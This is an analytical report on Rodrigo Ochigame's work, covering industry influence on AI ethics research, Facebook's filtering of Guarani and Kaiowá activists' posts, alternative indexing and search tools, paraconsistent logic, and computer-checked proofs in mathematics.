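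In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) closely examine an audit that FAccT published in 2021. The audit covered software that scored job applicants by how closely they resembled an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics, which sold the software, was much smaller than the companies Ochigame writes about. The software met the audit's standard, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines that each group's pass rate must be at least four fifths of the highest group's. If 50 of every 100 men pass, for instance, at least 40 of every 100 women must too.

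Pymetrics had paid the university team and agreed with them on what the audit would cover. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and the lead academic sat on FAccT's executive committee. The paper disclosed the funding and the audit's limits, and stated that the company had not altered the methods or results. Young and colleagues don't show that the result was wrong. They think the paper probably wouldn't have been submitted if the software had failed, which is a fair suspicion but still a guess. Pymetrics later advertised the product as "independently audited".

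The more important influence here was probably on what the audit tested. Tossing a coin for each applicant would also pass the four-fifths test, given enough applicants. Narayanan notes that, as far as he knows, vendors of hiring software have never let outsiders check whether it predicts job performance. An honest and correct audit can therefore lend respectability to a product that may not work, which is close to what Ochigame means by legitimation.

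The choice of significance threshold can also bias a finding. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold of 0.1 when they measured benefits to users' well-being. In studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics corrected more strictly for the number of tests. In one of these studies, they found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform, but dismissed it as not significant at an adjusted value of 0.076. The stricter practice is better, but Meta's researchers did not apply it to the benefits.

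The same article describes how money can skew a field even if every researcher stays honest. Suppose ten people study facial recognition. Five work on equalising its error rates and five on whether the police should have it at all, and each publishes two papers a year. A company then funds the first five, who hire students and publish six papers each. The share of papers on error rates rises from half to three quarters, although nobody has changed their mind. Even if companies only paid for research they already liked, which is the mildest reading of Ochigame's evidence, their funding could still shift the field as a whole in their favour.

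Research on social media shows signs of such a drift. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft that was recent enough to disclose, but readers could see such a tie in only 20% of the papers. Industry ties were common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms. The researchers admit that they can't show funding caused the difference. The choice of topic may instead lead to the tie, since someone who wants to run experiments on users may need a company's help.

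Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at AI as a whole and measured the share of papers at ten leading conferences that acknowledge company funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are far below 58% because they count funding for individual papers, while Abdalla and Abdalla count any funding over a professor's career. The rise covers the years Ochigame writes about, but none of the ten conferences specialises in ethics, and the study measures how often papers are cited, not what they conclude.

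The clearest cases of companies interfering with findings involve their own staff. Besides Gebru's case, Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". An employer has power over what its staff publish that a funder doesn't have over a professor. There is also a good case for academics accepting industry money. Phan and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, say that it has unquestionably supported a great deal of high-quality, independent work. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study, reports that companies also hold data academics need on how people use their products.

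### Whether ethics delayed law

Ochigame documents two attempts to shape legislation, Microsoft's lobbying in Washington state and the Partnership's statement on SB 10, but names no law that academic ethics research delayed or weakened. Ochigame infers that effect from how well the research suited the companies' position. Narayanan thinks the general claim that small improvements forestall deeper reforms is "hard to test empirically". Testing it would require knowing what a legislature would have done if nobody had offered it a fairness tool.

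The MIT-Harvard fund complicates Ochigame's argument. Its grantees included the ACLU, which campaigned against face surveillance, and Etulain and colleagues list a ban on the technology in Massachusetts among the policy changes that grantees linked to their work. Money that Ochigame describes as serving the companies' agenda thus helped bring about restrictive regulation. This evidence is limited because the foundation that managed the fund's finances commissioned the evaluation, which relies heavily on what grantees said about themselves. Advocacy groups also received only 5% of the money, while academic institutions received 80%. One campaign doesn't refute Ochigame's claim, which was about the majority of well-funded work.

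Not all technical researchers saw their work as a substitute for reform, either. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accepted that much technical work took an unjust status quo for granted. They argued that computing could still help people who wanted fundamental change, for example by measuring a problem or by showing where a technical fix must fail. The argument about arrest records is an example of the latter.

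Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI in the United States. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and more law. One might expect the opposite if companies used research to hold off regulation. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone, but it did not examine private lobbying or how industry money shapes research. Tran and colleagues also cite Yew and Judge's argument that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies. This extends the worry from fairness to safety, which the essay does not do.

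Ochigame's essay predates today's main AI laws, so applying its three options to them is this report's interpretation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is partly restrictive because it bans practices such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of pictures to build facial recognition databases. It is also partly moderate, since it allows many risky systems if their makers test and document them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These two laws are closest to moderate regulation, although Ochigame defined that option by technical adjustments and the laws mostly require disclosure.

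One of the European bans is narrow. The Act forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, but it permits tools that support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime. The Partnership on AI's statement on SB 10 attributed a similar view to many experts, that nobody can justly be detained on a score alone. Ochigame had dismissed that passage as meek. The Act's preamble also cites ethics guidelines that an expert group with members from industry wrote for the European Commission in 2019. Voluntary principles did not prevent a binding law in this case, though they may have softened it.

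### Ethics itself or its use by companies

Some critics have concluded that AI ethics is worthless. One of them, Luke Munn, whom Phan and colleagues quote, calls it dangerous because it takes up expertise and money that more effective work could use. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, coined "ethics bashing" for the habit of dismissing ethics as such because companies misuse it. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2021), she argues that the bashers and the companies both mistakenly treat ethics as a thing one can own or display, such as a board or a list of principles. Bietti sees ethics as a way of asking what would make a society more just, and argues that people need it to judge between policies, including kinds of regulation. She also rejects the idea that philosophy competes with political organising.

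Ochigame is not quite an ethics basher, since they complain that the Partnership stood in the way of "an honest exploration of ethics" and object to risk scores on moral grounds. But they end the essay by saying that moral and political deliberation about computing will remain secondary to profit until the law restricts harmful technologies. Bietti could fairly reply that legislators have to deliberate before they know what to restrict. Ochigame would probably answer that campaigners against police facial recognition had already done that deliberating, and that more seminars would only have given the companies time.

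In his political-economy account, *AI Ethics as Subordinated Innovation Network* (2023), James Steinhoff accepts that AI ethics is ethics washing but thinks the research itself is more useful to companies. People they do not employ work on problems the companies have indirectly chosen and produce results the companies can build into their products. Dwork's recollection of why Microsoft encouraged her work fits this well. If Steinhoff is right, sincere researchers serve the companies better than cynical ones, because their methods work. His account does not explain as well the results that others can use against a company, such as ProPublica's comparison of error rates in COMPAS.

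In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026), a philosopher and interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that criticism of AI can itself become a way of hiding our own responsibility for the values and behaviour these systems embody. We don't all share that responsibility equally, since a defendant with a high risk score is less responsible than the court that bought the tool. But Ochigame's account does include responsible parties outside the industry, since California's legislators wrote SB 10 and MIT chose to stay in the Partnership.

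Governments also helped to make universities dependent on company money. Phan and colleagues describe how public funding has shrunk in Australia, where on average about 17% of applicants win the leading grant for early-career researchers. Many of the rest turn to subjects that industry will fund. The legal limits on surveillance that Ochigame demands would not change that dependence.

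## Ochigame's work on other ways to search, classify and reason

Ochigame wants the law to restrict some technologies, but much of their scholarship is about how people could build computing on other assumptions. Their first published study examined a land conflict in Mato Grosso do Sul, a state in western Brazil. Ochigame is from that state, according to the press interview *Big tech companies hold consumers and governments hostage with dependency-based discourse* (2025).

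### Who gets heard on Facebook

About 45,000 Guarani and Kaiowá people, most of them in that state, were in dispute with agribusiness over land. The Brazilian government had confined them to eight reservations totalling 18,000 hectares and sold their other land for farming. The 1988 constitution gives indigenous peoples a right to land they traditionally occupied, but only once the government recognises the claim, which it often fails to do. Communities therefore march back to their land and set up camps, and many farmers hire militias to attack them.

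Ochigame and Holston (2016), in *Filtering Dissent*, asked how Facebook affected what the public learned of the Guarani and Kaiowá land struggle. A team from the Guarani and Kaiowá assemblies, called Aty Guasu, posted reports on Facebook because the mainstream press hardly ever quoted indigenous activists. Ochigame did the fieldwork in May and June 2014. In Campo Grande, the state capital, Ochigame asked strangers in the main square, acquaintances and non-indigenous activists what they had seen. Some had seen press stories about "indigenous invasions of farms", but only the activists had seen posts by indigenous activists.

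To find out why, Ochigame and Holston tested several platforms, compared the feeds of different accounts, and read patents and company research. They concluded that Facebook selected and ordered posts by popularity, similarity, social ties, payment, subscription and time, and that the first four worked against Aty Guasu.

Popularity depended largely on likes, and the Portuguese version of Facebook translated "like" as *curtir*, which is closer to "enjoy". Few people will say they enjoy a video of a shooting or a photo of a funeral. Most such posts had no likes, so Facebook was less likely to show them. Famasul, the state's farming federation, gained reach by paying to promote its posts. One promoted post that described indigenous people as invaders drew more likes and comments than its next dozen unpaid posts combined.

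Facebook mostly showed people what their friends had posted. Among 2,048 Facebook friends of a group that supported the movement, indigenous and non-indigenous users formed two clusters, and few posts passed between them. Facebook also favoured posts similar to those a user had already liked, so most people saw articles from only one side.

Ochigame and Holston compared the pages of seven organisations in April 2015. The last column below, which is not in their article, adjusts for the size of each page's following.

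| Facebook page | Page likes | Likes per post | Shares per post | Likes per post for every 1,000 page likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aty Guasu | 5,154 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| Famasul (agribusiness) | 49,194 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 0.19 |
| Catholic missionary council | 20,278 | 19.6 | 24.5 | 0.97 |
| Survival International (indigenous rights) | 147,957 | 229.4 | 156.3 | 1.55 |

Aty Guasu had by far the fewest likes per post, which Ochigame and Holston treat as a sign of low visibility. But for its size it did about as well as Famasul, and the two organisations that sympathised with indigenous peoples did five to eight times better than Famasul. So the figures don't show that Facebook's ranking favoured agribusiness in general, though they fit the article's narrower point that outside organisations reached many more people than the Guarani and Kaiowá did. Even that point is uncertain, because likes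 don't measure views and a small following may itself result from poor visibility.

The clearest evidence that ranking mattered is the success of a tactic that got around it. In October 2012 a court ordered the eviction of a Guarani and Kaiowá community, and Aty Guasu published an open letter. Sympathisers changed their surnames on Facebook to "Guarani-Kaiowá". Facebook filtered posts but displayed users' names next to everything they wrote, so people saw the unfamiliar surname and asked about it or looked it up. Google searches for the two words rose sharply, and activists held demonstrations in more than fifty cities. Facebook then banned the surname, even for users who were Guarani or Kaiowá, and attendance at the support group's meetings fell from about eighty to three.

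Ochigame and Holston conclude that freedom of speech is not enough online. Almost anyone can open an account and speak, so activists also need what they call a "politics of audibility", a struggle over who gets heard. Every feed must have some order, so they don't demand neutrality. They propose laws that would make platforms publish their filtering methods, more tricks like the surnames, and new non-profit platforms where users could choose or even program their own filters. They admit that publishing the methods wouldn't by itself change the ranking. A law requiring publication is also much milder than the bans Ochigame called for three years later.

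### An index without a ranking

Ochigame's essay "Informatics of the Oppressed" (2020) describes an earlier attempt to let people be heard, made in the Catholic Church of the 1970s. The title alludes to *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* by the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. A book in Portuguese, *Informática do oprimido*, followed in 2025.

The essay looks for alternatives to the way search engines measure relevance. The best-known measure is PageRank, Google's first ranking method. In its basic form, each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, so a page with a score of 6 and three links gives 2 to each. A page ranks high if many high-ranking pages link to it. Ochigame and Holston call this a measure of popularity, a more sophisticated version of counting academic citations. If no other page links to a report from a village, the report will score close to zero, however much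 it matters to the people there.

One of Ochigame's cases is Cuba, where a socialist state supported experiments in information science. Cuban specialists worked between the English-speaking tradition and Soviet *informatika*, whose influence *Historical-Epistemological Reflections of Information Science* traces.

The other case took place mostly without a sympathetic government. Brazilian liberation theologians, who wanted the Church to help the oppressed organise, set up an "intercommunication network" while military dictatorships censored the press. P2P Foundation's *Liberation Theology Intercommunication Network in Brazil and Latin America* reproduces Ochigame's account of it. Groups around the world mailed short texts about their situations to offices in Rio de Janeiro and Paris. The organisers translated each text into four languages and sent it free to participants in more than ninety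 countries. They published every text that met a few basic requirements, without editing it.

A later volume collected nearly a hundred texts from 1977 and 1978 and indexed them elaborately, without marking any as more important than another. Each text had a code made up of a letter for its type and a number for its order of arrival, such as "e35" for a case study of cotton growing in Chad. The volume's sixteen sections covered different kinds of domination, such as over rural workers or in housing. Each text appeared in only one section, but the indexes of other sections could list it too, so a reader looking up education would also find "r3", a summary from the section on health. A final index sorted texts by the people affected, including women, children and ethnic groups.

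In 1977 a small, women-led community in rural England sent in a text that called the Catholic Church "an instrument of domination". The organisers published it with a note restating their commitment to free expression. Conservative bishops complained, and the Vatican ordered the project to stop, but some of the Brazilians carried on until 1981.

An index like this suits a hundred texts better than a billion, because a reader can't look through ten million entries under one heading, so the entries have to be ranked. The headings weren't neutral either, since they presented every situation as a form of domination. But readers could see the headings and disagree with them, which is harder to do with a hidden ranking score.

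### Search Atlas

Ochigame also designs software. According to Leiden University, Ochigame worked with the Society for Cultural Anthropology to develop Relata, a tool that lets scholars index humanistic literature together. *Search Atlas* (Ochigame and Ye, 2021) describes a better-known tool. Katherine Ye was then a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University.

Search Atlas has a single search box, like Google's homepage. Google has more than 100 geographic versions, and the tool uses Google Translate to put the query into the default language of each version it consults. It then shows three lists of results side by side, as The Living Library describes. A third-party program collects the results from Google, according to Vice's *This Tool Shows How Google Changes Its Search Results Around the World*.

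Ochigame and Ye tried an image search for "Tiananmen Square". The British and Singaporean versions of Google returned images of tanks and soldiers crushing the 1989 protests, while the version for China showed a tourist sight, according to Slashdot's *A New Tool Shows How Google Results Vary Around the World*. Ochigame told Wired, in a remark quoted by Gizmodo, that "any attempt to quantify relevance necessarily encodes moral and political priorities."

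The three lists show that results differ, but not why. Google may rank the same pages differently, each language may have different pages to rank, or the translation may have changed the meaning of the query. Luo, Puett and Smith (2023) found the same kind of difference for queries such as "Buddhism", "colonization" and "Iran", where Google's results reflected the dominant views in the language of the search.

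A program that collects results also lacks a person's browsing history. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of searches on Israel and Palestine, lists imitating users realistically among the difficulties of such research. But browsing history may matter less than one would think. In an experiment reported in *Web Search Personalization During the US 2020 Election*, 150 simulated users in 25 American cities entered identical queries about the election every day. The results differed between places with different politics but not between users with different partisan browsing habits. This supports the choice to compare places and languages, and it fits an argument in *Filtering Dissent* that personalisation as such is not what narrows the views people see.

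### Reasoning from a contradiction

In the dissertation *Remodeling Rationality*, Ochigame moves from how software ranks texts to the logic behind computing, and argues that computational rationality is open to "radically distinct alternatives". The dissertation includes a history of non-classical logic in Brazil. The best-known Brazilian system, paraconsistent logic, lets people reason from contradictory information. Newton da Costa began to develop it in 1958.

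In classical logic a single contradiction proves everything. Take a statement A, its negation not-A, and any unrelated statement B:

1. A. (Assumed.)
2. Not-A. (Assumed.)
3. A or B. (From line 1, because an "or" statement is true if either part is.)
4. B. (From lines 2 and 3, because line 2 rules out A and leaves only B.)

If one file in a land registry lists a farm as indigenous land and another lists it as non-indigenous, a classical reasoner could use that contradiction to prove that a single person owns every farm in Brazil.

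In da Costa's systems, line 3 follows but line 4 does not. Line 4 relies on not-A to rule out A. If both can hold at once, "A or B" may be true because of A alone, and B can still be false. Da Costa also restricts a second classical route to B, which is to assume not-B, point to the contradiction between A and not-A, and conclude that not-B must be wrong.

Neither restriction applies to every statement. As *Paraconsistent Logic and Its Place in Latin American Philosophy* explains, da Costa added a way to mark a statement A as "well-behaved", which means that A and not-A do not both hold. For such statements the usual rules return, including line 4. The registry's staff could therefore reason classically about most farms and more cautiously about the disputed one, though they couldn't use the logic to determine whose land it is. Ordinary databases also hold contradictory records without producing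 absurd conclusions, because nobody programs them to apply line 4 to everything they contain, but da Costa gave a general account of when that step is safe.

*Paraconsistent Logic and Its Place in Latin American Philosophy* also presents this logic as a symbol of the region's intellectual independence from Europe. But Stanisław Jaśkowski published a paraconsistent system in Poland in 1948, and the American David Nelson developed another in 1959, both independently of da Costa, so we can't conclude from the mathematics alone that a different place produces a different logic.

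### Whether the alternatives are radical

*Remodeling Rationality* also covers non-binary Turing machines from India after independence. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It reads one symbol at a time from a tape and follows a fixed table of rules for what to write, which way to move and what to do next. A non-binary machine uses more than two symbols.

One objection is that extra symbols don't change what a machine can compute. A binary machine can imitate one that uses 0, 1 and 2 by writing these symbols as 00, 01 and 10 and replacing each of the other machine's steps with a few of its own. It will be slower but will give the same answers, and the same method works for any finite number of symbols. An ordinary computer can also run a program that follows da Costa's rules. So if "radically distinct" means able to compute what ordinary computers can't, the claim is false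 for da Costa's logic and for any Turing machine with finitely many symbols.

Ochigame's claim, though, is about rationality, and two systems can run on the same hardware yet apply different standards for a good answer or a valid step. One computer could run PageRank or print the theologians' index, and its users would read different texts as a result. In a later essay on mathematics, Ochigame makes the related point that every formal language leaves out some knowledge and makes some kinds easier to express than others.

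This defence works well for paraconsistent logic, since classical logicians and da Costa disagree about whether B follows. It works less well for extra symbols, because the binary machine reproduces both the other machine's answers and each step towards them. A historian can still ask why people in India wanted such machines, but that makes only their reasons distinctive, not the computing itself.

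Ochigame doesn't seem to want a single system to replace the current one. According to the Jain Family Institute, they said "My hopes are not for a new model" at a talk that covered da Costa's logic and algorithmic fairness. Ochigame is turning their dissertation into a history of unorthodox computing during the Cold War, which will also cover unconventional neural networks.

### Machine learning in science and mathematics

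Ochigame's second large project, *Beyond "Ground Truth"*, is a historical and ethnographic study of how scientists use computational models, especially machine learning. The Dutch Research Council funds the project, which according to Leiden University covers fields including pure mathematics, particle physics and climate science. Engineers use "ground truth" to mean the data they treat as correct when they train or test a model. For pretrial risk scores, arrest records serve as ground truth.

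In *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, an essay published in the American Mathematical Society's *Bulletin* in 2024, Ochigame (2023) argues that mathematicians have never agreed on a single test of a proof. Ochigame borrows two ideals from the philosopher Ian Hacking, the Cartesian ideal that a person grasps the whole proof at once and the Leibnizian ideal that anyone can check each step mechanically. Mathematicians today hold that a valid proof could in principle be traced back to axioms, but hardly any of them do this. In practice they rely on specialists who understand the parts.

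Computers have strained this arrangement before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by reducing the problem to fewer than two thousand cases, which a computer then checked. Mathematicians could follow the strategy and the program, but the proof was further from the Cartesian ideal than earlier proofs, and many were uneasy about it.

Proof assistants such as Lean go further towards the Leibnizian ideal, because a program checks every step. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they have in mind. In 2020, three mathematicians defined one modern geometric object in Lean. They first had to write thousands of lines of other definitions and theorems, and then had to compare the result closely with the original paper. So Ochigame rejects the idea that such software could make peer review unnecessary. Reviewers would also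 still have to judge whether a theorem is important.

When Ochigame wrote the essay, they knew of no important theorem that a computer had first proved with little human guidance. They predicted that if such a proof appeared and nobody could understand it, mathematicians would debate intensely whether to trust the programs that had found and checked it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct the next day. Nobody could have read the whole proof by then, so anyone who accepted it that day had to rely on the checking software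 and on people's reading of the statement it had checked. Ochigame had described something close to this as a potential standard of proof, without arguing for or against it.

Ochigame also asked who pays for this work, as they had in the essay on AI ethics. The US National Security Agency funded early research on using proofs to check programs because it was concerned about computer security. Microsoft, Google and Meta invested later, and Microsoft was the main developer of Lean when Ochigame wrote. Ochigame argued that such companies use mathematics partly to show off their AI and attract investors. Ochigame also feared that if computing power came to determine who proves theorems first, mathematicians would depend more on corporate and military sponsors.

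As a remedy, Ochigame proposes changing how mathematicians give credit. At present most of it goes to whoever completes a proof first. Ochigame wants more to go to the gradual, collective work behind a result, and expects that people will increasingly have to explain proofs produced by computers. That need may already be growing, since Collas (2026), a mathematician who thanks Ochigame for discussions about AI and Lean, writes of a move "from proof scarcity to proof abundance". Ochigame could not say whether mathematicians would properly value the work of explaining a proof that someone else had been credited with.
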